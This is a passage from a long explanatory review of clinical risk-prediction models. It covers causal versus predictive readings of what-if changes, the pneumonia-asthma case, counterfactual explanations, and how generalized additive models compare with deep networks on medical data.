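Some of this support is indirect. The evidence cited for an interaction between blood urea and potassium is that urea is associated with the development of chronic kidney disease, and that abnormal potassium is associated with more deaths among patients with the disease. These findings make the interaction plausible, but neither shows that the effect of potassium on mortality depends on urea.

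These methods are also better suited to researchers than to clinicians. A researcher wants to know which interactions exist in patients, and so wants to discard those found only in the network. A clinician checking a sepsis model needs to see the discarded ones, because an interaction that the model uses but that doesn't occur in the body is a likely source of wrong predictions. DeepROCK would try to filter out such an interaction, and it would do this in a network trained specially for the purpose, not in the one that produced the alert.

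## Does changing an input in the model show what would happen to the patient?

Entering a normal potassium value in the arrhythmia network lowers the predicted risk for a patient on a full dose of digoxin from 50 to 7.6 percent. This does not show that giving the patient potassium would lower the actual risk by the same amount. A model trained on hospital records bases its estimate for normal potassium on people who already had it, and they may differ from this patient in ways that potassium tablets would not change.

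Suppose severe heart failure raises the risk of arrhythmia and also leads doctors to prescribe diuretics, which lower potassium. The numbers are again invented:

| | Risk with low potassium | Risk with normal potassium | Share of low-potassium patients | Share of normal-potassium patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe heart failure | 20% | 15% | 80% | 20% |
| No severe heart failure | 8% | 3% | 20% | 80% |

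A well-calibrated model with potassium as its only input predicts a risk of 17.6 percent for low potassium and 5.4 percent for normal potassium, a difference of 12.2 points. But if tablets reduce the risk by 5 points in both groups, as the table suggests, treating the low-potassium patients lowers their risk only to 12.6 percent. The other 7.2 points come from heart failure, which the tablets don't treat.

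The model estimates P(arrhythmia | potassium = normal), the risk among people with normal potassium. The doctor needs P(arrhythmia | do(potassium = normal)), the risk if someone makes this patient's potassium normal. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026), a review of models that predict the course of a disease, calls reading such forecasts as treatment effects "semantic overreach". It warns that a model may keep predicting well even when its estimates of treatment effects are unreliable.

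### Pneumonia and asthma

The asthma pattern that Lipton describes comes from a mid-1990s project, centered in Pittsburgh, to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 US hospitals. One method was a neural network with 63 inputs, eight hidden units and about 600 weights.

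The records covered only patients in hospital. To use them for decisions about home treatment, the researchers had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) made the same assumption when they used a program that learns if–then rules. One set of rules labeled 1,521 of 4,352 test patients as low risk. Of these, 15 died, which met the project's target of about 1 percent, but all 1,521 had received hospital care.

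A finding about asthma showed why the assumption was dangerous. On one of the project's datasets, the rule-learning program found that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*). When the team asked its doctors about the rule, they said it was probably a true pattern, according to Caruana (2017) in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. People with asthma tend to notice breathing trouble and seek help early, and hospitals often sent those with pneumonia straight to intensive care. This care was so effective that they died less often than other patients, so their low risk in hospital did not mean they would be safe at home.

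Testing the models on more hospital patients would not have revealed the problem. Those with asthma would also have received intensive care, so a model that treated asthma as protective would have predicted their outcomes well.

Logistic regression learned the same pattern, but anyone could see the negative weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number. The neural network was more accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 on one dataset, but it had no single weight for asthma's overall effect. The asthma input fed into hidden units with the other inputs, so its effect could vary from patient to patient. The researchers inferred that the network had learned the asthma pattern because the simpler models had learned it from the same data, but nobody found the pattern in the network itself.

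Caruana and colleagues could have tried to repair the network, for instance by retraining it without the asthma patients or without the asthma input. They say they rejected the network because they didn't know what else might need fixing. Caruana later wrote that removing the asthma input does not solve the problem. One likely reason is that a network can partly recover a missing input from related ones, such as wheezing.

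Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used the 14,199 records to train a more readable model, with a curve for each input and a few pairwise interactions. It again rated asthma as protective, and also chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The rule-learning program had not found these two patterns, so it was reasonable to worry about unknown problems in the old network, although nobody has shown that it contained them.

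Whether the asthma pattern is a mistake depends on how people use the model. Caruana points out that an insurer estimating how many patients will die under current care should include it. A doctor deciding whom to send home needs to know how likely a patient is to die without hospital care, which these records do not show.

Another study, Pneumonia PORT, enrolled patients treated at home as well as in hospital between 1991 and 1994. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used data on 2,287 patients from that study, and a neural network again predicted best. But doctors had decided who went home, and they presumably chose the milder cases. Good results for those patients don't show that the patients treated in hospital would have done as well at home.

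### Combinations that no patient has

A what-if question can also describe a patient who could not exist. Systolic blood pressure is the peak pressure during a heartbeat, and mean pressure is the average over the whole beat. A patient with a pressure of 120/80 has a mean of about 93. If someone changes the systolic pressure to 85 but leaves the mean at 93, the mean is higher than the peak, which is impossible.

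Training fits a network to the patients in its data, so it does little to determine the output for such a combination. Interactions make this worse. Let s stand for low systolic pressure and m for low mean pressure, both running from 0 (normal) to 1 (very low), and suppose that they never differ by more than 0.1 in any patient. A network might compute:

log-odds = −3 + 1.5·s + 1.5·m + w·ReLU(m − s − 0.1)

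The last unit is off for every real patient, so the weight w has no effect on any prediction in the training or test data. It changes a prediction only when someone enters a normal systolic pressure for a patient with very low pressure without also changing the mean pressure.

| Weight w | Risk for the real patient (s = 1, m = 1) | Risk after changing only s to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 18.2% |
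| 4 | 50% | 89.1% |
| −4 | 50% | 0.6% |

With w = 0, the model is additive. Patients whose s and m differ slightly help determine its two weights, and enough of them determine its output for every other combination of s and m. In the network, no number of such patients can determine w. If a unit is off for all the training data, its weights stay at their random starting values, unless the training method shrinks unused weights toward zero. Starting weights are usually much smaller than 4, but a large network may have many such units.

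Even an ordinary value can be absent from the data. In the pneumonia records, 91 percent of patients had a heart rate recorded as 0, the code for a normal or missing value. Caruana and colleagues found no recorded rates between 40 and 120, and they noticed this only because the model's curve for heart rate looked odd. A doctor who entered 80 to see the effect of a normal heart rate would have described a patient unlike any in the data.

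The same problem arises when a model combines several kinds of data. *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* warns that changing a laboratory value while keeping an incompatible history or image can produce an example that makes no clinical sense. COMPOSER's inputs include the recent history of each measurement, so anyone who changes a potassium value also has to change its history to match.

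### "The prediction would change if..."

Some software searches for what-if changes automatically. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to a patient's inputs that would give a different prediction, such as "low risk" instead of "high risk." *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* describes the usual approach, which looks for an altered record c that is close to the real record x but has a prediction close to a chosen target. One common form is:

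minimize (f(c) − target)² + C · distance(c, x)

A larger C favors smaller changes over reaching the target exactly. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* presents a version for survival models, where the target is a minimum difference in expected survival time.

Suppose the arrhythmia network raises an alarm at a risk of 10 percent or more. For the patient with severely low potassium and a full dose of digoxin, at least three changes would bring the risk just under 10 percent:

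- reducing the low-potassium input from 1 to 0.12
- reducing the digoxin dose from 1 to 0.12
- reducing both to 0.56

All three are valid, and which one counts as smallest depends on how the software measures distance. The changes add up to 0.88 in all three. Changing both inputs is smallest by straight-line distance, while changing only one is smallest by the number of inputs changed. In the additive model, correcting potassium or stopping digoxin alone would not be enough, because the risk would still be 18.2 percent. Either change alone is enough in the network because it removes most of the interaction.

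The three explanations suggest different treatments, and the formula contains no medical reason to prefer one. It doesn't include why the patient takes digoxin or what would happen if they stopped. Some software, such as DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), deliberately offers several options. DiCE penalizes options that are too similar and lets users limit how far each input can change.

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, July 2026) shows how such an explanation could mislead. The study used a deep network that estimates a ward patient's risk of dying or needing intensive care within 24 hours. To bring the estimated risk below the alarm threshold, the explanation software replaced as few of the patient's 55 inputs as possible with values from other patients. In one example, it lowered the heart rate, breathing rate and amount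 of oxygen delivered, and raised the systolic pressure.

Oxygen is a treatment, and patients who need a lot of it are usually very ill. A high value is therefore a useful warning sign, but turning the oxygen down could harm them. The asthma pattern also arises because the data reflect how clinicians treated sick people. Clinicians in this study wrote 23 comments about counterfactuals, of which 15 were negative and only four were entirely positive.

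Another recent example makes it easy to confuse improving a number with treating a disease. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* (Alalawi, 2026) uses DiCE to find which changes in blood markers would switch a prediction from cirrhosis to healthy donor. One of these markers, albumin, falls because a scarred liver makes less of it, so an albumin infusion would raise the number without repairing the liver. Alalawi more sensibly proposes comparing the suggested changes with those seen in patients after successful antiviral treatment.

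*Stacked Ensemble Model With Explainable AI for Early Detection of Heart Disease* gives an example in which the prediction changes to low risk if LDL cholesterol and ST depression both fall, and suggests that doctors and patients could discuss these as goals if they are medically possible. The explanation presents both changes in the same way. Trials have shown that lowering LDL cholesterol prevents heart attacks, but ST depression is a change in the electrocardiogram that can indicate poor blood supply to the heart, so making it disappear is not a treatment in itself.

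Some researchers therefore want counterfactuals to describe actual treatments. Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*, argue that the smallest change that flips a prediction is not a sound basis for clinical recommendations, because treatment takes time and has to be causally plausible. They also warn that current methods are unreliable when measurements vary slightly, as they always do in practice. Limiting the software to realistic changes helps, but a realistic change in an input may still not affect the patient's outcome.

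### What would justify a causal reading

A randomized trial gives the most direct evidence of whether giving potassium affects arrhythmias. If patients are randomly assigned to receive potassium or not, the two groups should be similar in heart failure and everything else, so a difference in arrhythmias can be attributed to the treatment.

For the pneumonia decision, Cooper and colleagues considered such a trial unethical because it would send some severely ill patients home. They suggested randomizing clinicians instead, so that only some could consult the model. If those clinicians treated more patients at home and their patients did at least as well, this would support using the model, but it would not show that each input affects patients the way it affects the model's prediction.

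Without a trial, researchers need to state their causal assumptions. In the heart-failure example, they could compare patients with low and normal potassium within each group and then average the results over the low-potassium patients, which gives the correct 12.6 percent. This works only if heart failure is the only important difference between the patients being compared, both groups include people with normal potassium, and raising potassium with tablets has the same effect as having normal potassium to begin with.

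A more detailed approach is Pearl's structural causal model, a set of equations for what causes what. *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (2025) describes three steps for using it. One infers unmeasured background factors from the patient's data, sets the treatment to its new value, and then recalculates everything that depends on it. A change in systolic pressure would carry through to mean pressure. But the paper describes such a model as too difficult to build from data with many inputs, and instead uses a method that searches for the smallest change that flips a prediction. This method can't show that the change would help a patient.

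No calculation based on the pneumonia records alone could have estimated the risk of sending patients with asthma home, because the records had no information about such patients at home.

### What a what-if check can still reveal

Changing an input shows how that input affects the model's output. Janizek and colleagues note that interactions between inputs cause the model's output but do not necessarily cause anything in the patient. A clinician can therefore use a what-if check to see how the model behaves and judge whether that behavior makes sense.

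Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data*, trained a transformer on the hospital records of more than 300,000 patients to generate what happens next, including prescriptions and deaths. To test it, they first listed how raising a patient's age, creatinine or C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation) should affect deaths, long stays and use of the antiviral drug remdesivir. They then made these changes to 195 admissions for covid-19 and ran 256 seven-day simulations for each version.

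Seven of the nine results went in the expected direction, though not all the differences were statistically significant. Raising age had no consistent effect on remdesivir use or long stays. Simulated deaths rose with creatinine, while remdesivir use fell, in line with advice to use the drug cautiously in patients with poor kidney function. The model had therefore learned how doctors respond to a creatinine result as well as how the result relates to the patient's health. The simulated deaths reflect both, so they do not show the effect of kidney damage if treatment stayed the same.

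The same kind of check could have exposed the asthma problem in the 1990s network. The researchers could have switched asthma from "yes" to "no" in each asthmatic patient's record and seen whether the predicted risk rose. They could have tested all 46 clinical findings this way, looking at individual patients as well as the average in case an effect appeared only in some.

A model can give an odd result without being wrong. In Caruana and colleagues' model, the risk among patients with cancer was highest in the youngest and lower in those who developed it later. Raising a young cancer patient's age in the model could therefore lower the predicted risk, even though aging does not protect against pneumonia. The researchers think this pattern appears because childhood and adult cancers differ.

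Other problems are harder to find by changing one input. Caruana and colleagues worried that the network might rate pregnant women as low risk because they, too, received aggressive care. The 46 findings in the larger dataset did not include pregnancy, so there would have been no pregnancy input to switch off. A network trained on that dataset could have learned the pattern only indirectly, from a combination of inputs such as sex, age and laboratory values.

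## Can a model with few, visible interactions predict as well?

In 2015, researchers found that their new pneumonia model rated asthma as protective. They could see the mistake on a chart and correct it because the model gave each input its own curve and let only a few pairs of inputs interact. A hospital has little reason to use a deep network if a model like this predicts as well. If it predicts worse, the hospital has to decide how many extra missed cases to accept for a model its staff can inspect.

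### Curves instead of weights

A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each weight in a regression with a curve:

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x1) + f₂(x2) + … + fₘ(xm)

Here β₀ is a constant, and each function f converts the value of one input into an amount of log-odds. The regression with a curve for blood pressure was a simple GAM. A GAM with pairs, or GA2M, also contains functions of two inputs, but only for selected pairs:

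log-odds = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The explainable boosting machine is a GA2M that builds its curves from small decision trees, each a short series of questions such as "Is potassium below 3.2?" As *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023) describes, the program takes each input in turn, fits a tree that uses only that input to predict the model's remaining errors, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the input's curve. It repeats this round many times. According to *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023), the fraction is small so that the order of the inputs matters little.

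A tree's output changes only at its cut points, so the finished curve has steps. The program also repeats the fitting on random samples of patients and averages the resulting curves, which makes the steps smoother. The more these curves differ at a given point, the more uncertain the average is there.

### Which pairs to add

Fitting every possible pair of inputs would be slow, and many pairs would capture chance patterns. *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (2023) explains how the explainable boosting machine avoids this. It fits the single-input curves first, then screens the pairs with a quick method called FAST. For each pair, FAST fits a rough model to the remaining errors and records how much they shrink. Only the pairs that shrink the errors most enter the final model.

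Suppose the program tries to reproduce the arrhythmia network's log-odds for the four patients in the earlier table, all equally common:

| Patient | Network | Best curves without a pair | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal potassium, no digoxin | −3 | −3.5 | +0.5 |
| Severely low potassium, no digoxin | −2.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Normal potassium, full dose | −2.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Severely low potassium, full dose | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

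Changing the potassium curve can't remove these errors, because two patients with the same potassium have errors in opposite directions. A function of both inputs removes them completely, so this pair would rank high. FAST can also find a pattern like XOR, since it tests every pair, including pairs whose inputs have no average effect individually.

A GA2M can't exactly represent an interaction among three inputs, but it can often come close. Suppose only patients with severely low potassium, a full dose of digoxin and very low magnesium get an extra 2 in log-odds. If all eight combinations of the three findings are equally common, the best GA2M predicts an extra 1.75 for these patients and is off by 0.25 for every other combination. But a GA2M would capture nothing of a three-input XOR, in which the outcome depends on whether the number of findings is odd.

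A clinician sees one chart for each input and one colored grid for each pair. For the patient with both risk factors, these might show 0.5 for potassium, 0.5 for digoxin and 2 for the pair. Adding the constant of −3 gives log-odds of 0. The model calculates its prediction from these numbers, so no explanation method has to estimate them. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, contrasts this with SHAP charts of a model built from many trees. In those charts, people with the same value of an input get different scores, and the chart doesn't show which other inputs are responsible.

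### A small network for each input

A neural additive network has the same structure as a GAM but uses a small neural network to learn each curve. In the model of death after surgery by Lee and colleagues, each continuous input has its own network, with one hidden layer of 50 units and an output between −1 and 1. A final unit takes a weighted sum of these outputs, so the inputs can't interact in log-odds.

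Yes-or-no inputs go straight to the final unit. An arterial line, a tube for measuring blood pressure inside an artery, adds 0.993 to the score of any patient who has one, as it did for two patients in the test data who died.

Developers can add a network for a selected pair of inputs, but Lee and colleagues left pairs out to avoid cluttering the charts. Koike lists several later designs, including one that estimates the uncertainty of each curve. In another, the inputs share building blocks so that the method works with more inputs.

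### Why the charts can still mislead

The same GA2M can have several correct sets of charts. In the arrhythmia example, the potassium curve can rise by 0.5, with a grid that adds 2 when both risk factors are present, or it can rise by 1.5, with a grid that adds 0.5 for patients with both or neither and subtracts 0.5 for patients with only one. The curve can also be flat, with potassium's whole effect in the grid. With suitable constants and a matching digoxin curve, all three versions make identical predictions.

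*Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) points to this problem and a remedy, the functional ANOVA decomposition. The decomposition moves as much of the effect as possible into the single-input curves and leaves in the grid only what those curves cannot express. The result is the version in which the potassium curve rises by 1.5.

But that number depends on the hospital's patients. In a hospital where only 5 percent of patients take digoxin, regardless of their potassium level, the curve rises by 0.6. In both hospitals, low potassium adds 2.5 for a patient on the full dose. A clinician who reads the potassium curve without the grid will therefore underestimate the effect of low potassium in patients on the full dose, for whom it is largest.

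Correlated inputs cause a similar problem even without interactions between pairs of inputs. If two blood pressure measurements always rose and fell together, slopes of 2 and −1 would give the same predictions as slopes of 0.5 and 0.5. In the network by Lee and colleagues, risk rose as the minimum diastolic pressure fell, but decreased as the average fell. A clinician looking only at the curve for the average might conclude that low pressure is safe.

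There may also be too many charts. According to *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity*, the default was to include the ten highest-ranked pairs, and a model with hundreds or thousands of terms becomes much less transparent. Koike describes a default of five pairs per input, so a model with 21 inputs would have 21 curves and 105 grids, or 126 charts in total. People can easily follow two variables at a time, but nobody could review that many charts during a shift.

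Koike adds that many of the charts are too jagged to compare with medical knowledge. *BAM* proposes an alternative with 15 charts, each with a single smooth peak or valley.

### How much do interactions add?

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, compared ten models on answers from 442,067 people in a US health survey. The models used 37 inputs to identify people who had ever been diagnosed with a heart attack. Six of them show what each kind of flexibility adds:

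| Model | What it can represent | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Straight lines | 0.8405 |
| Logistic regression with splines | Smooth curves | 0.8407 |
| Explainable boosting machine | Curves and selected pairs | 0.8430 |
| Neural network | Curves and interactions of any size | 0.8432 |
| CatBoost (many decision trees) | Curves and interactions of any size | 0.8439 |
| TabICL (pretrained transformer) | Curves and interactions of any size | 0.8440 |

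Smooth curves added almost nothing. The explainable boosting machine gained another 0.0023, although part of this gain may come from how it fits curves differently. Unrestricted interactions added at most 0.001 more.

The choice of inputs mattered far more. Earlier studies of this survey reported an AUROC of about 0.89 using two inputs that often result from finding heart disease: a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease, and a chest CT scan. Removing these two inputs lowered every model's AUROC by about 0.05.

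The effect of sex on predictions was also visible in the readable model. At a single alarm threshold, the model detected 89 percent of past heart attacks in men but 75 percent in women. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced the gap from about 13 percentage points to 4. Some gap remained because other inputs still carried information about sex. Deleting those terms and also adjusting the model's constant separately for women and men reduced the gap to 1 point. Using separate thresholds for women and men worked just as well, including for XGBoost, another model built from many trees, so the hospital would not need a readable model to make this correction.

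In Koike's results, the benefit of including pairs of inputs depended greatly on the data. Adding pairs to an explainable boosting machine cut the typical error in predicting bicycle rentals from 99.8 to 49.4. When the task was to predict diabetes from 21 health indicators, adding pairs raised the AUROC only from 0.829 to 0.831. Logistic regression reached 0.825 on the diabetes data, and a five-layer neural network did no better. *BAM*, with its 15 simple charts, had an error of 66.0 on the bicycle data and an AUROC of 0.824 on the diabetes data.

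A study of falls also found a small gain. Yan and Tsaftaris (2026), in *Explainable AI to Guide the Design of Interpretable Prediction Models From High-Dimensional Data*, used the records of 220,341 people aged 50 or older in Lothian, Scotland. They trained a model made of many decision trees to predict falls and related injuries within a year, then used SHAP to decide how to improve a Cox model, the standard regression for the time until an event. They dropped 15 of the 59 inputs and let the effects of four others (age, frailty, body mass index and area deprivation) follow curves. They also let age interact with stroke, osteoporosis, frailty and loop diuretic use.

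The C-index rose from 0.715 to 0.719. In 1,000 comparisons between two people, the new model would put about four more pairs in the right order. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gain, 0.001 to 0.007, excludes zero. However, the gain comes from all the changes together, so the interactions' share is unknown.

When Yan and Tsaftaris started with all 409 available inputs, removing 304 of them and adding only two interactions raised the C-index from 0.713 to 0.722. Most of the gain probably came from removing inputs, which left fewer chance patterns to fit. SHAP was useful for designing the prediction model, which was still a regression.

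Lee and colleagues tested an additive network, which fits a separate curve to each input and leaves out interactions, on 11,997 surgical patients, of whom 87 died. Its AUROC was 0.921, compared with 0.912 for logistic regression. Its average precision, roughly the share of alarms that are correct across all thresholds, was lower, at 0.176 compared with 0.207. With so few deaths, both differences could be due to chance. Deep networks and random forests had earlier reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.93 for the same outcome, so leaving out interactions did not obviously lower the AUROC.

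### Interactions in genetic scores

Experiments in other organisms have found many interactions between genes, so genetic data might suit neural networks better. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many DNA variants to estimate a person's tendency toward a disease or trait. Kelemen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores*, trained neural networks for 28 traits on data from 125,000 people in the UK Biobank. To measure what non-linearity contributed, they compared these networks with versions without activation functions, which reduce to linear models.

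With only genetic inputs, the non-linear networks explained a median of 6.9 percent more variation, in relative terms, than the linear ones. But they performed only 93 percent as well as existing linear scores. Adding environmental inputs raised this to 95 percent.

Even the advantage over linear networks can be misleading. Neighboring DNA variants tend to be inherited together, so two measured variants may jointly indicate a third, unmeasured one that affects the trait. A network may then appear to have found an interaction between the two. In simulated data with no interactions, the non-linear networks beat the linear ones by 3.7 percent. Kelemen and colleagues greatly reduced this problem by weighting each variant by its effect in an existing score.

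They also simulated traits that came entirely from four-way interactions, and the non-linear networks were only about 10 percent better on these. As in the three-way example above, simpler terms can capture much of a complicated interaction.

Other studies have found larger benefits. *Large sample size and nonlinear sparse models outline epistatic effects* (Verplaetse, Passemiers and colleagues, 2023) reports that a neural network outperformed additive models for inflammatory bowel disease when there was enough data and the network's complexity was limited. *Deep integrative models for large-scale human genomics* found an AUROC gain of 0.04 over a linear model for type 1 diabetes, one of eight traits selected from data on more than 400,000 people. Some diseases may therefore involve interactions strong enough to improve prediction, even if most traits do not.

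### A small gain can hide a large error

Two models with nearly identical AUROCs can still disagree about individual patients. Suppose the arrhythmia network gives the true risks, 10 percent of patients have severely low potassium, and 5 percent take a full dose of digoxin, independently of each other. Only one patient in 200 has both risk factors. A logistic regression without the interaction, fitted to a large sample of this population, would give that patient a risk of about 20 percent, when the true risk is 50 percent.

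Yet both models have an AUROC of 0.56. Each ranks patients with both risk factors highest and patients with neither lowest. They differ only in how they rank patients with only low potassium against patients only on digoxin, and this doesn't affect the AUROC because the two groups have the same true risk. The regression's average predicted risk is also correct. Anyone who compared the models only on AUROC and average predicted risk would conclude that the interaction was useless.

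A hospital can check for such errors by comparing predicted and observed risks in groups where doctors expect an interaction, such as patients with low potassium who take digoxin. If the regression predicts poorly in such a group, a GA2M can include a term for that one pair of inputs and remain readable.

### Newer models on ordinary tables

In 2019, a systematic review by Christodoulou and colleagues found that machine learning performed no better than logistic regression for clinical prediction. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* says that its evidence is inconclusive and that many of the studies it covered had a high risk of bias. A review of stroke models, *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, found a similar pattern. Regression models had an average AUROC of 0.83 and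 machine-learning models 0.81, but the machine-learning results ranged from 0.65 to 0.98, possibly because many of the samples were small.

Since then, researchers have developed tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which are transformers pretrained on millions of simulated tables. TabPFN takes the records of the hospital's past patients and the new patient as input and returns the new patient's predicted risk. It doesn't fit any weights to the hospital's data, so there are no hospital-specific weights for a clinician to examine.

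*Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on eight datasets from a hospital in China. The table shows three of these, along with results from *Integrating multiple data sources to predict all-cause readmission or mortality* (a study of patients with substance misuse) and *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease using TabPFN*.

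| Data | Regression | Best complex model |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital, dataset 1 | 0.831 | 0.887 (TabPFN) |
| Chinese hospital, dataset 2 | 0.785 | 0.786 (CatBoost) |
| Chinese hospital, dataset 5 | 0.887 | 0.901 (TabPFN) |
| Readmission or death | 0.710 | 0.739 (XGBoost) |
| Parkinson's disease | 0.728 | 0.822 (TabPFN) |

The gain ranges from almost nothing to 0.09. The largest gain comes from a small Parkinson's sample, in which results varied between test groups by about 0.05 for TabPFN and about 0.09 for regression. Some networks designed for tables also did very badly in the tests by Wu and colleagues. TabNet, for example, had an AUROC of 0.350 on dataset 1, which is worse than guessing.

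On tabular data, most of the benefit of complex models doesn't require a deep network. Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026), in *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, compared the deep network TabPFN with 12 older methods on 12 tasks. TabPFN beat the best older method in two tasks and lost in ten, mostly by less than 0.02 in AUROC. Choosing the best of 12 for each task favors the older methods, but the comparison still gives little reason to prefer TabPFN. The methods that beat it all combine many decision trees, and they run faster but are hardly easier to understand.

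*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports similar results for the newer TabPFN-3. On MIMIC and eICU, two collections of US intensive-care records, TabPFN-3 scored 0.792 and 0.759, while XGBoost scored 0.819 and 0.792. Using only half of its 24 layers changed TabPFN-3's scores by at most 0.003. On smaller diabetes and heart disease datasets, it scored slightly higher than XGBoost.

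Pretrained models may help most when samples are small. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients whose true risks were known and compared calibration in 48 scenarios. In 44 of them, the pretrained model TabPFN-3.5 was as well calibrated, within a fairly wide margin, as a form of logistic regression designed for rare events. It was better calibrated in the other four, which all had only 200 patients and an event rate of 3 percent.

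Those four scenarios included one with interactions and one with only straight-line effects, so the advantage did not depend on interactions. But the main measure groups patients by predicted risk, so it can miss errors that cancel out between subgroups.

Ebrahim also found that a GAM was the worst-calibrated model with 200 patients. Fitting curves takes more data than fitting straight lines, so a hospital with few patients may have to use a plain regression to get a readable model that works.

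### Long records, images and signals

Each column in the tables above has a clinical meaning. Records that cover many years are harder to reduce to such a table, because the order and timing of events may matter. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) lists results on *EHRSHOT*, a public collection of records from a single institution. CLMBR, a transformer pretrained on sequences of medical events, had an average AUROC of 0.824 across intensive-care admission, long stays and readmission, compared with 0.719 for logistic regression.

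For new diagnoses, however, logistic regression scored higher on average, at 0.749 compared with 0.707 for CLMBR. These averages depend heavily on celiac disease, where CLMBR scored 0.557 and logistic regression 0.758. CLMBR did better for high blood pressure and heart attacks.

The way researchers prepare the data also affects the result. Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025), in *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, counted diagnoses and drugs in 388 broad categories, separately for the past year and the time before it. When they predicted from each patient's earliest eligible visit, models using these counts had the highest AUROC in five of eight tasks. A pipeline in which one language model summarizes the record and another classifies the summary had the highest AUROC in the other three, and CLMBR had the highest in none.

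Gao and colleagues call the counts simple and interpretable, but they entered them into TabPFN and LightGBM, another model built from many trees, and such models are hard to follow even when their inputs are simple.

Other recent studies found clearer gains from sequences. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on 2.8 million laboratory results from 3,905 patients to predict 162 complications of cancer and its treatment. The transformer's average AUROC was 0.024 to 0.070 higher than that of models that did not process the results as a sequence, including models given summaries of how the values had changed.

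*Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025) found that foundation models for health records predicted cancer three years ahead better than XGBoost did one year ahead. With about 27,000 inputs, XGBoost generally beat logistic regression. But for some tasks, a very simple rule is enough. *One Loss to Rule Them All* (2026) notes that using a patient's last laboratory value as the prediction for the next one works better than several foundation models.

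The case for deep networks is strongest for images, waveforms and free text, because a single pixel, voltage or word means almost nothing alone. A dark pixel may belong to a tumor, a blood vessel or the background, depending on the pixels around it. In an electrocardiogram, the thousandth measurement may fall on a heartbeat in one patient and between beats in another. In a note, "pain" means something different after "no." An additive model would have to give each input the same effect everywhere or learn a separate curve for every position.

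Images can also contain information that the record lacks. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* describes a study of diabetic eye disease in which adding photographs of the retina to the patient's history raised the AUROC from 0.881 to 0.988. The gain needs confirmation in other hospitals. It also reflects both the photographs and the network that reads them, and a doctor's reading of the same photographs might supply much of the same information.

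### The dispute over accuracy

In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for using readable models for high-stakes decisions rather than explaining black boxes afterward. Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong for some cases, because if it always matched the model, people could use the explanation instead. Rudin also rejects the idea that readable models are generally less accurate when the inputs are meaningful measurements. Developers who can see a model's mistakes can correct them, which may improve its predictions.

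The opposing view is that complex models find relationships that readable ones miss, and that patients are worse off when those relationships are ignored. *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025) found that XGBoost predicted falls in hospital better than a readable score did. The readable score still improved substantially on the tool in use, and would fit into the existing workflow.

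The first dataset from Wu and colleagues shows how much worse a simpler model can perform. At the thresholds they chose, logistic regression detected 83.7 percent of patients with the outcome and TabPFN detected 88.0 percent, with almost the same rate of false alarms. Among 1,000 patients with the outcome, the regression would miss about 43 more than TabPFN. A hospital could not ignore that difference just because the regression is easier to read.

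But this comparison doesn't refute Rudin, because plain logistic regression is only the simplest readable model. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Shaktah and colleagues tested a GAM with pairwise interactions, which might have closed much of the gap. Researchers did include one in the heart attack survey, and it scored within 0.001 of the best model.

For tables with a few dozen meaningful inputs, the evidence mostly supports Rudin. A hospital should start with a regression or a GA2M, and ask anyone who proposes a deep network to show that it predicts better on the hospital's own patients, including those whose inputs are suspected to interact. For images, waveforms and free text, Rudin's opponents are right that an additive model of the raw data would lose too much accuracy.

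Long records fall between these cases. Deep models sometimes score several hundredths higher in AUROC than regression does. But clinicians could not follow a regression with 27,000 inputs either, so the hospital would first have to find a much smaller set of inputs that predicts nearly as well.

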